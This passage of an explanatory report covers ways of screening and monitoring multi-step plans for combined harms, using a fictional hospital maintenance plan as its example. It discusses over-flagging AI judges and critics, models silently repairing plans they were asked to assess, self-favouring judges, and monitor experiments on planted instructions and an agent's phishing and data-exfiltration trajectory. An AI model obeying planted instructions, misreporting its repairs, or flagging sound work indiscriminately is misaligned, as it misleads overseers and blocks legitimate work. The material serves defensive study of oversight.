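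A devil's advocate argues against the plan whatever they think of it. In a related method, *dialectical inquiry*, the critic also proposes an alternative. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that both methods worked better than simply taking expert advice. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, describes an experiment in which 25 groups worked on a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. The extra time seems worthwhile for a plan with irreversible steps.

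A sincere objector may be more useful than an assigned devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a real dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate. The advocate's own opinion was either unknown to the group, known to match the assigned role, or known to contradict it. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a researcher on dissent suggests that one reason devil's advocates work less well is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is only pretending.

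An assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one, so these findings are compatible. The hospital should therefore start by privately asking the electricians, nurses and records staff whether they object to anything in the plan.

An AI model instructed to attack the plan is always an assigned critic. If it objects to every plan it reads, its objections are little evidence that this plan is flawed. Its instructions should let it report that it found nothing serious, and the managers should check how often it does so on plans they already know to be sound.

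### Guide words applied to the hospital plan

Structured hazard analysis depends less than a premortem on somebody thinking of the failure, because reviewers ask the same questions about every step. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, as a systematic examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment. The team goes through the process part by part with a list of guide words, such as "none", "more" and "too early".

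*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) applies a similar idea to decisions and commands. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain that STPA grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems, and that most of these accidents begin, much like combined harm, with unsafe interactions between parts that are each working as designed.

An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, then the dangerous conditions that could lead to them, and then who controls what. For each action, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) asks whether harm could follow if someone doesn't take it, takes it in a harmful form, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time. Here is one pass over the three steps in the hospital plan:

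| | Step 41: service the generators | Step 96: move the patient records | Step 158: retire the old alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | Worn generators fail in a later power cut | Costs stay high | The old alarm breaks down unnoticed |
| Done in a harmful form | A bad repair leaves a generator faulty | The move corrupts some records | Workers disconnect the wrong alarm |
| Wrong time or order | The mains power fails while the generators are out | Staff need the records in an emergency | The power fails before a new alarm is working |
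| Wrong duration | Servicing overruns | The move overruns | The ward waits weeks for a new alarm |

The managers could deal with most of these problems without comparing steps. The timing row is different because all three answers involve an emergency, and a power cut would set off all three.

Two rules of STPA keep a reviewer from dismissing this danger. First, the reviewer must assume the worst conditions in which the action could take place, which here means assuming that the storm comes. Second, the reviewer does not yet consider whether anything would prevent the harm. Someone reading step 41 in the ordinary way might approve it because the ward alarm would warn staff of a power cut. A reviewer using STPA records the danger anyway and only later asks what would protect the patients. For step 41, the protections are the alarm and the records, and the schedule shows that both will be out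 of use in the same week.

Asking four questions about each of 200 steps produces 800 answers, which takes 40 hours at three minutes per answer. That is four times as long as reading the plan once, but far less than the 2.5 years needed to examine every group of three steps. Someone then has to sort the answers by event and date, because if three people each wrote "dangerous in a power cut" under their own subgoal, nobody would notice the clash. Guide words also can't reveal a function that nobody has recorded.

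### Playing the plan against opponents

In a war game, one team carries out the plan on paper, week by week, while other teams play the people and events the first team has to deal with. For the hospital, these might be a supplier, a trade union and the weather. After each round, umpires decide what happened.

The opponents in a war game need to see the plan and want to defeat it. A weather team that picked the week of its storm at random would hit the dangerous week in about one game in 52, while a team that had read the schedule would choose that week every time. War games are most useful for plans whose success depends on how others react, such as a merger, because guide words are little help in predicting a rival's response. But each game follows a single course of events, so surviving one is weak evidence that a plan is safe. The umpires are also limited by what they know. An umpire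 who didn't know that the old alarm was the ward's only one would wrongly rule that the patients survived.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so engineers have started giving it to language models. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. Checking those rows at three minutes each would take a person ten hours, so people still have much of the work to do.

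Reports conflict on how well language models perform STPA. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA with ChatGPT to a car's emergency braking and to electricity demand management. It found that ChatGPT might be inadequate on its own but could outperform experts when carefully set up. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on STPA tasks from real projects, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes language models as effective at working through a checklist of guide words.

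Other tests went worse. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write complete HAZOP worksheets from the same diagram of pipes and instruments. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which perhaps 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, a manager shouldn't trust an analysis just because it looks like an expert's.

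*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from industrial car-safety projects in which the car produced drive force that nobody had asked for. The models almost always identified who was in danger, but the best score for matching the experts' account of how the accident would unfold was 0.2 out of 1. When the models then assigned each case a risk class, the best score was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models placed 41.0% of dangerous cases in the lowest class, up from 14.9%.

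The models often left out facts about the setting. In one case, the experts described a car running downhill toward another vehicle, but the model described a straight road. The published summary of that case doesn't mention a slope, so the model may not have been given that fact. Either way, it filled in a harmless detail. A model reviewing the hospital plan could likewise fill in ordinary weather.

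Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, did not follow up on their own earlier answers or treat the system as a whole. This weakness matters even more for combined harm, because an analyst with it could fill in every cell of the hospital table and never compare the columns.

Models also invent things. Among their errors, Tetteh and colleagues list citing safety standards that don't exist and writing requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), which tested models on household tasks, some models misread information about the scene and reported hazards that weren't there. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns that a model told to make the best case for a weak plan may repair it without saying so, then approve the repaired version instead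 of the one proposed. The tutorial advises asking the model to list any repairs separately.

Several groups have tried to make the analysis more dependable. Tetteh and colleagues wrote software that creates a blank entry for every action and every STPA question. The model must fill in each entry by describing a danger or explaining why the question doesn't apply. Reviewers should still repeat an analysis before relying on it, because an impressive early gain in coverage disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues reran their test under fixed settings. *PreFlect* (2026) describes an agent that criticises its plan before acting, using a list of past planning errors. The researchers built the list from tasks that the agent had sometimes completed and sometimes failed, because criticism without such experience tends to become speculative.

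Asking the planner directly about hazards also helps. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), 15 models identified flawed premises much more often when their instructions told them to look for errors. Without that instruction, o4-mini did so only 4.0% of the time. In SafetyALFRED, models often ignored hazards during a task even though they could correctly name the same hazards when asked. A planner's failure to mention a danger is therefore weak evidence that it can't recognise one, and asking separately for a hazard analysis takes little effort.

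Little of this research shows what models find that experts miss. Wu and colleagues score a model by how closely it matches an expert analysis, so a model would get no credit for finding a real hazard that the experts overlooked. To measure this, researchers would have to mix the model's extra hazards with hazards identified by people, then have a new group of experts judge them without knowing the source of each.

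### Who should go first

Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an AI draft can narrow the range of hazards human analysts think of. Analysts spend their time checking the hazards it lists and doubt themselves when they think of one it omits. Siddique estimates that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying the draft. Neither this figure nor the paper's formulas come from an experiment on hazard analysis, but the concern fits the evidence on automation bias. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI system's abilities.

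The hospital's staff should write their own list of hazards before they see the model's, because reading it first could make them overlook hazards the model missed. People in a premortem likewise write alone before anyone speaks. Suppose the staff would find 60% of the hazards alone, the model would find 50%, and their misses are independent. Working separately, they would find 80% between them. If the staff read the model's list first, and this halved their chance of finding each hazard the model had missed, the total would fall to 65%.

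### Testing the reviewers with planted faults

None of these methods measures how often a hospital's own reviewers catch a dangerous step. Many airports address the same problem with baggage screeners by using *threat image projection*. The X-ray software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then tells the screener it was a test.

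A hospital could do the same with plans. A coordinator would take an ordinary plan, move three harmless steps into the same week so that together they became dangerous, and send the plan through the usual review. Reviewers would know that tests happen but not which plans contain them. The coordinator would also have to record every change and reverse it before anyone acted on the plan.

If reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted faults, their measured recall would be 75%, but with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Catching 30 out of 30 would show, with 95% confidence, that recall for such faults was at least 90%. Showing that it was at least 99%, with the same confidence, would require catching 299 out of 299.

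Reviewers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the reviewers who caught 15 of 20 planted faults also found six real ones. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were originally eight and two remain. If reviewers catch real faults only half as often, there were 16 and ten remain.

The test doesn't show which of these is right, because planted faults resemble what the people who planted them imagined. Someone who plants scheduling clashes learns how well reviewers catch scheduling clashes, but not whether they would notice a fuse box that the generators and the alarm secretly share. That gap matters most if the planner intends harm. Reviewers also see dangerous plans more often because of the tests, which may keep them more alert than they would otherwise be.

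The coordinator can reduce the problem by asking outsiders to write some of the faults and by reporting recall separately for each kind of fault. If an AI model writes the faults, a different model should review the plans, since two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. Accident reports are a better source because their faults are real rather than invented. Gallop and Bischoff's torpedo plan worked this way, and a hospital could disguise old plans that ended badly and add them to the plans under review.

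## Tests of automated screening before a plan is carried out

A person needs ten hours to read each plan in which a coordinator has planted faults, whereas software can go through 200 steps in minutes and doesn't tire. Some automatic checks apply fixed rules about which tools, arguments and amounts a plan may contain. Others simulate a formal version of the plan and test it against constraints. The most flexible checks ask a language model how dangerous the plan is. Rules and simulations are dependable for dangers that someone described in advance. A language model may detect a danger nobody listed, but it can also raise many false alarms.

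### Fixed rules

*AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a voice assistant for desktop computers that uses a simple filter. A language model turns the user's request into a plan, and the filter rejects the whole plan if it has more than eight steps or if any step uses a tool outside a list of eleven. It also rejects the plan if the request or the text of any step contains one of about thirty forbidden patterns, such as commands that wipe a disk. Since "password" is one of the patterns, the assistant would refuse to type a note reminding someone to change their password. Sinha doesn't measure how often the filter wrongly rejects harmless requests.

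The planner can also call itself to write a further plan for a subgoal. The filter checks each of these plans separately, so it could miss harm spread across several short plans. A filter for the hospital would have to track the total harm across all dozen subgoals.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the written requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. They found that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents' behaviour. Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Five needed software that tracks the order of actions or where information flows. A limit on how many of the hospital's safeguards may be out of use at once would need similar software, because it has to keep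 track of earlier steps.

Simple checks still prevent many violations. Without them, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% of the airline tasks, although its instructions included every requirement. GPT-4o did so in 52%. The checks make such violations impossible, provided their code is correct. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. In the car test, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, apparently because the agent received an explanation when an action was rejected and then tried something better. Hong and colleagues applied their rules to each action before the agent took it. The same rules can be applied to a whole plan, but only if the plan already contains the details. For example, a rule about which alarms may be disconnected can't be applied when step 158 reads "retire alarm systems that are no longer needed".

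Code can't reliably enforce some requirements, such as a neutral tone, a ban on invented facts or anything that depends on common sense. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing some vague requirements with cruder, exact ones. An airline that wants its agent to offer compensation only on request could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". A hospital could forbid any work on backup power between fixed dates, though this would occasionally delay a harmless repair in calm weather.

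Knowing which rules to write is harder. For the medical records assistant, Hong and colleagues ran an automated version of STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, which produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Ten of the requirements they classed as enforceable needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. Letting a language model write the rules saves work but gives up the guarantee, since the model may write the wrong ones. Research on agent safety offers little help. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% either stated no requirements for the agent or stated only undefined goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

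### Simulating the hospital plan

The best-known program for checking formal plans is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004. It takes a description of the possible actions, a starting state, a goal and a plan, all written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. VAL then runs the step-by-step check described earlier. It also handles steps that take time and overlap, which matters when three pieces of work fall in the same week.

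In a formal version of the hospital plan, step 41 requires the generators to be in place and makes them unavailable until the servicing ends. Step 96 requires a working copy of the patient records and makes the records unavailable during the move. Step 158 requires the old alarm to be connected and removes it. The managers add one constraint:

at every moment, mains power is on **or** the generators are ready.

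| | Mains | Generators | Is a power source available? | Would one be available if the mains failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three steps | On | Ready | Yes | Yes |
| After step 41 | On | Out of use | Yes | **No** |
| After step 96 | On | Out of use | Yes | **No** |
| After step 158 | On | Out of use | Yes | **No** |

The plan passes because nothing in the formal description can turn off the mains, so a power source is available throughout. If the managers add to the description a storm that may cut the mains at any moment, the checker rejects the plan at step 41 and can report the reason. They could then add a step that connects a hired generator before the servicing starts, and the plan would pass when checked again.

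The constraint concerns only power, so it does not cover steps 96 and 158. Even with the hired generator, the staff would have neither an alarm nor the records for a week, and the managers would need to add further constraints to rule that out. The simulation is quick and exact, as the theory of plan checking suggests, but its result depends on whether someone thought to include the storm.

### Turning prose into a formal plan

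Somebody also has to write the formal version, and language models can do this, but their translations may look correct when they are wrong. *Planetarium* (Zuo et al., 2024) asks models to translate short descriptions of planning problems, such as rearranging blocks, into PDDL. Software could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations and find a plan for 94.4%, but only 24.8% matched the problem described in the text. A checker would have processed most of the wrong translations without reporting an error.

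GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes on block puzzles, but real plans contain ambiguity that better translation can't remove. "Service the generators during the week" could mean one after another or all at once. If the translator assumes one after another, the simulation will always show a generator ready, and the checker will approve the plan even though servicing them all at once would leave the wards without backup power. Models doing hazard analysis have similarly filled in harmless details.

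In a 2023 paper on using language models to build world models for planning, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft formal descriptions of more than 40 actions. Automatic validators and people then corrected the drafts before a conventional planner used them. Validators are good at catching broken syntax, but only a person who knows the hospital can tell that step 158 removes the ventilator ward's only alarm. It would probably help to translate the formal steps back into plain sentences and ask the electricians whether each one is true.

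Some systems check planned actions against a formal policy instead of running a full simulation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes two of these, GuardAgent and VeriGuard, and notes that both need precise, hand-engineered specifications. Writing these specifications becomes more burdensome as agents take on more open-ended work.

### What machine proofs now reach

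Formally checking computer programs now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with a partner, Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude worked on the compiled code, the form a processor runs, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

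A reviewer can trust proofs written by Claude without having to trust Claude itself. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does no harm if the model writes nonsense on its first attempts. This is a rare case in which a reviewer can rely on work by a much more productive system, and it supports the view that checking work can be easier than producing it.

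The guarantees are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), 239 test programs built on the libraries are guaranteed to finish without crashing or misusing memory, but only for inputs under 64 megabytes and within a model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. The guarantees don't rule out other errors, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong address.

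Programs are also easier to model accurately than hospital plans. Engineers designed the processor and wrote down what every instruction does, so the model of its behaviour can be nearly exact. No such document exists for a hospital, where the wiring may have changed since the drawings were made, a battery may have lost its charge, or an electrician may misread the work order. A proof that the plan is safe for patients would hold only if the real hospital behaved like the model.

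### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. The framework has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on a probability, for instance that the chance of the wards losing all power stays below one in a million.

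Requiring a proof is attractive for plan screening because the check doesn't depend on the planner's honesty. A planner that intended harm would have to meet the same requirement as one that had overlooked the weather, and it couldn't do so by searching through thousands of plans for one that merely looks good.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require far more detailed models and measurements than people can obtain. Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world at best. The objection is strongest for the plans people most want to check, such as those relying on new biology or on how millions of people will respond.

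The framework's supporters can reply that an inexact model can still represent its uncertainty, and a verifier can require a plan to be safe across the whole range of possibilities. This works well for the hospital's power supply, where engineers can list the sources and how each one fails. It works less well for the hospital as a whole, because if the model allows for the chance that any old device has a vital function nobody recorded, the verifier will never approve removing a device. The proposal therefore looks most useful for protecting a few well-understood quantities, and the managers would have to screen the rest of the plan by other means.

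### NEXUS and the problem of intent

NEXUS, the system of Hossain and colleagues, screens a plan with rules and a statistical estimate of risk before the agent uses any tool. Nine rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspending, and each violation is graded by severity. A separate component searches the steps for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious web addresses. A small statistical model then calculates a risk score from nine features of the plan, including its length, its estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible.

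NEXUS blocks a plan that has two critical violations. If a plan has only one, the risk score determines whether NEXUS blocks it or asks a person to confirm it. NEXUS also refers plans with a high violation to a person, and it sends plans with a medium violation back for revision. On 128 test plans, it flagged 97 of the 103 harmful ones and 1 of the 25 harmless ones. It chose the right response for 64.1% of the plans, compared with 36.7% for the rules alone. The researchers generated the test plans from the same templates as the training data, and they treat the results as an upper bound.

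NEXUS was also tested on a harder set of 200 plans, written without the rules' vocabulary. It allowed only 19 of the 35 plans it should have allowed. It marked no plans for revision, although 40 needed it, and allowed 15 of those 40 unchanged. This is discouraging for the hospital, whose plan needs a revised schedule. GPT-4o, judging the same plans, chose the right response 55.5% of the time, compared with 43.5% for NEXUS. GPT-4o took more than a second per plan and NEXUS took a fraction of a millisecond, but the difference hardly matters for a plan that will take months to carry out.

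The clearest failure was on AgentHarm, an outside collection of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. NEXUS flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks and, by calculation from its published precision, about 68% of the harmless ones, which is about as good as flagging 70% of plans at random. Many of the harmful and harmless tasks use the same tools, and NEXUS received the list of tools without the user's request. A plan that collects people's home addresses, writes each of them a letter and posts the letters could be a charity appeal or a campaign of threats, and no analysis of the steps' structure can distinguish the two.

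Showing the checker the request helps only when the request is honest. The hospital plan is also dangerous even though nobody there wants to hurt a patient. A structural check can catch accidents of that kind if it tracks what earlier steps did. In a further test, Hossain and colleagues wrote 95 sequences of requests that became unsafe only in combination, along with 25 harmless ones. Without a record of earlier requests, NEXUS caught none of the 95. With a record of exposed data, accumulated permissions, past violations and money spent, it caught all 95 and flagged none of the harmless ones. The score was perfect partly because the same researchers wrote the sequences and chose what to record.

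### Language models as judges

A language-model judge can read the plan, the request and any background documents together, without anyone translating them into a formal language. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct test of such judges, Pre-Exec Bench, which contains 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. A language model wrote a harmless plan, and then a language model, often a different one, made it dangerous by changing a single action, replacing several in a row, or abandoning the task partway. The most deceptive version changed the middle of the plan and kept the original ending. The researchers kept only the pairs of plans that all three human reviewers approved.

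Huang and colleagues report recall and overall accuracy, from which the false alarm rates follow:

| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 31% |
| Safiron (trained for this task) | 97% | 7% |

GPT-5 flagged nearly every plan, so its recall alone would make it look like an excellent reviewer. But it was only 1.04 times as likely to flag a risky plan as a harmless one, which means a flag was almost no evidence of risk. Different instructions might have led it to flag fewer plans.

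The researchers trained Safiron, a much smaller model, on about 20,000 plans into which they had inserted risks in the same four ways. They kept the benchmark's plans out of the training data, but the training still covered the kinds of change Safiron would meet in the test. At the base rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, a million plans would include 100 catastrophic ones. Safiron would catch 97 of them and raise about 67,000 false alarms. Its explanations are less reliable than its alarms. It identified the right category of risk in about 65% of the risky plans it caught, so an investigator who checked only for that category would often look for the wrong danger.

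Newer general models seem to be better calibrated. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 1,992 plans for household and workplace robots, each with a picture of the scene. Half of the plans were unsafe. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both right about 80% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 caught roughly 68% of the unsafe plans and wrongly flagged 9% of the safe ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught about 86% and wrongly flagged 27%. A small model that the researchers trained on similar plans, also called PlanGuard, was right 87% of the time. General safety filters for offensive or criminal content, such as Llama Guard 4, did little better than chance.

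The same researchers ran one of the few direct tests of combined harm. In one example, a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe in the original scene, but together they could start a fire. The test had 50 such unsafe plans and 50 safe ones for the same tasks. Reading one step at a time, PlanGuard caught 30 of the unsafe plans and wrongly flagged 24 safe ones. Reading the whole plan, it caught 44 but wrongly flagged 27. Seeing the steps together clearly helps a judge notice combined harm, but it didn't help PlanGuard recognise harmless combinations. Its overall accuracy on whole plans was 67%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers didn't report how the larger models did on this test.

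### Facts and criteria that a judge needs

The pictures in the robot test supplied facts that the plans left out. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a judge that reads only text may miss a risk visible only in the scene. A judge may also need facts about the people affected. In *PSG-AGENT*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that suggests an over-the-counter painkiller for a headache, which is fine for most adults but dangerous for someone on blood thinners. They assembled about 2,900 test cases in which the right verdict depends on who is asking, and their system builds a profile of the user before it checks the agent's plan. A judge of the hospital plan would likewise need to know that patients are on ventilators.

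LPS-Bench shows that a judge can do well when it has the right information. Chen and colleagues built it to test planners, and gave 13 models 570 tasks that contain traps. A judge, DeepSeek-R1, read the full record of each run afterwards. Two people checked a sample of its verdicts, and the judge matched them in 202 of the 210 cases where they agreed with each other. However, the judge had a written criterion for each task that described what the agent had to avoid. A reviewer of the hospital plan would do equally well with a note to check whether the generators and the alarm are out of use together.

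The planners did much worse, behaving safely in an average of 29% of runs on tasks without a hostile user. The average was also 29% on tasks where the danger lay in the order of the steps, and the best model reached 62%. The most difficult tasks left out an important detail. The planners usually guessed it instead of asking, and they were safe in only 7% of those runs. Telling them to pause when a request was ambiguous helped only slightly and inconsistently. These tasks are much riskier than ordinary work, so the figures don't show how often planners fail in ordinary work, but they suggest that a reviewer should check first for details the planner assumed.

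Reasonable people may also disagree with a criterion. LPS-Bench classifies an agent's behavior as unsafe when it follows instructions too literally and ignores what the user evidently meant. Hong and colleagues object that in some high-stakes work, such as updating medical records, an agent probably should do exactly what it is told. Whoever runs a judge has to settle such questions beforehand, or the criterion will be applied inconsistently from one plan to the next.

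### Models that prefer their own work

Hospitals and companies have reason to be cautious about checking a plan with a copy of the model that wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models judging summaries of news articles tended to score their own summaries above others that people rated as equally good. This preference tended to be stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

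Suppose the hospital's electricians rewrite the maintenance schedule so that the generators stay in service during storm season. If the managers ask the planner's own model to choose between the two versions, it may favour the original and give reasons that sound sensible. The tests of this bias concerned the quality of news summaries, and models may be less biased when someone could die. A hospital can check this cheaply by collecting old plans that people made safer and counting how often the model chooses the dangerous draft. It could also remove the writers' names, though the model might still favour its own style.

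Using several different models as judges is a better precaution. PlanGuard labeled the plans in its robot dataset by a majority vote of three models. On a random 1% of the training plans, the vote agreed with experts' verdicts 96% of the time, more often than any of the three models did alone. No single model was responsible for most of the disagreements. The models were given a hint about the relevant safety precaution, so judges of a new plan can be expected to do worse. Voting helps less when the models are prone to the same mistake, as they might be if none of them had the information that the alarm and the generators share a fuse box.

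### Longer plans and unfamiliar harms

Most of the plans in these tests are short. In the data used to train Safiron, the median plan has 9 actions and the longest about 48. Nine actions contain 84 sets of three, compared with 1.3 million in the hospital plan. A judge that can compare every step with every other in a short plan may have to choose which steps to compare in a long one, and scores on short plans don't measure how well it chooses.

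The researchers also thought of most of the harms in advance. Huang and colleagues' models picked a risk from a fixed list and inserted it into a plan. The robot plans cover 12 types of hazard. PlanGuard's accuracy fell only from 90% to 85% on types that were missing from its training, which gives some hope for unfamiliar dangers. But these were household and workplace accidents that a person would recognise at once from a description. A catastrophic step by a very capable planner might not resemble any hazard that people have listed.

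A plan can also be dangerous because it lacks a step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that existing safety models and benchmarks mainly check whether an agent does something forbidden, and it examines duties that agents fail to carry out. The hospital plan, for example, would be far safer if it included hiring a spare generator. Nothing in steps 41, 96 or 158 is forbidden, and a judge that looks only for bad steps would not notice that this one is missing.

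Researchers could use the material they already have to test screening on longer plans. They could take a short plan whose steps are known to be harmful in combination, scatter those steps among 190 harmless ones, and measure how recall changes as the plan grows. They could do the same with the safe version of the plan to see how many false alarms the extra steps cause. None of the benchmarks described here includes such a test.

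## Experiments on monitoring a plan while it is carried out

Screening before approval checks the written plan, but the work rarely follows it exactly. Suppose the hospital's managers notice the clash and move the generator servicing to a calm week in spring. The contractor then postpones, and the agent rebooks the servicing for the week when it is moving the patient records. Rebooking is routine, and the plan the managers approved never contained this dangerous combination.

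Evidence also accumulates as the agent carries out the plan. Step 158 may list only the removal of old alarm systems. When the agent books an electrician to disconnect one, the trajectory shows which alarm it is, which ward it serves and that the generators are already out of use. A monitor can use these details if it reads the right part of the trajectory and flags the danger while someone can still act.

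### Designing a monitor

A monitor's designer chooses what it reads, how often it judges and how it scores. The simplest monitor reads only the agent's latest message, so it would read the booking for the electrician and nothing about the generators. A cumulative monitor reads the whole record so far, which takes more compute. If it rereads that record at each of 200 steps, it reads 20,100 steps' worth of text, about 100 times the length of the trajectory.

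A monitor can run after every message or only when the agent is about to act. A content monitor scores whether the text so far points to a harmful aim, while an action monitor scores whether the agent's latest action is harmful, using the rest of the text as background. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 trajectories and found that the choice between content and action monitoring mattered a great deal.

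Their trajectories cover two threats. In one, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of requests that each look harmless. In the other, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may or may not obey it. One language model, Gemma 4, generated the agents' messages and the simulated results of their tool calls, so the trajectories are probably more uniform than real ones.

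### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues define the *harm window* as the period in which a first alarm earns credit. It runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal.

The trajectory mentioned earlier, whose window runs from message 25 to message 68, shows how this works. By message 24, the agent has searched the web, created an email account and drafted a deceptive email to a company's staff. The draft alone harms nobody, so the window has not yet started. At message 25, the agent commits to sending the email. Staff reply with their passwords, and at message 51 the agent uses one to enter the company's system. At message 67, it announces that it will send the company's financial information to an outsider, and it does so at message 68.

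An alarm at message 14, when the agent writes the draft, gets no credit because it is too early. An alarm at message 60 gets full credit, although by then the staff have lost their passwords and an intruder is inside the system. The window therefore suits cases where the final act is the main harm. If an earlier act is already irreversible, a reviewer should end the window at that act.

Under the earlier rule, for example, at least two of the hospital's three safeguards must always be working. If the agent carries out steps 41, 96 and 158 in that order, the window opens when it commits to step 96 and closes when it completes step 158. An alarm during step 41 would be early, but it would give the managers the most time to change the schedule.

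### Judging actions and judging content

Pramod and colleagues summarise how well each monitor separates harmful from harmless trajectories using *AUC* (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful trajectory a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The measure uses only the highest score in each trajectory, so it does not reflect when the alarm comes.

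These are results for five monitors, all running on Gemma 4. The timing columns give the share of harmful trajectories in which the first alarm fell inside the window, with a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, harm in parts | In window, harm in parts | AUC, planted instructions | In window, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message | The action | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
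| Everything so far | The aim of the tasks | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Everything so far | The latest action | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Quotes picked from everything so far | How suspicious the agent looks | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |
| Requests and tool results so far | The aim of the requests | 0.95 | 14% | 0.51 | No usable threshold |

The content monitors did little better than chance on planted instructions. Every trajectory in that part of the benchmark contained a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, where the agent ignored it. A monitor that reacts to alarming text therefore flags harmful and harmless trajectories alike, but an action monitor can tell them apart by checking whether the agent obeyed.

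The same weakness appears when an agent refuses to go on. Pramod and colleagues cut off harmful trajectories at the first harmful commitment and made the agent decline instead. As content monitors, most models gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. Action monitors hardly ever flagged the refusal, but on most models they still flagged 28% to 48% of these trajectories because of something earlier. A hospital that counted alarms against a planner could therefore penalise one that had refused to continue.

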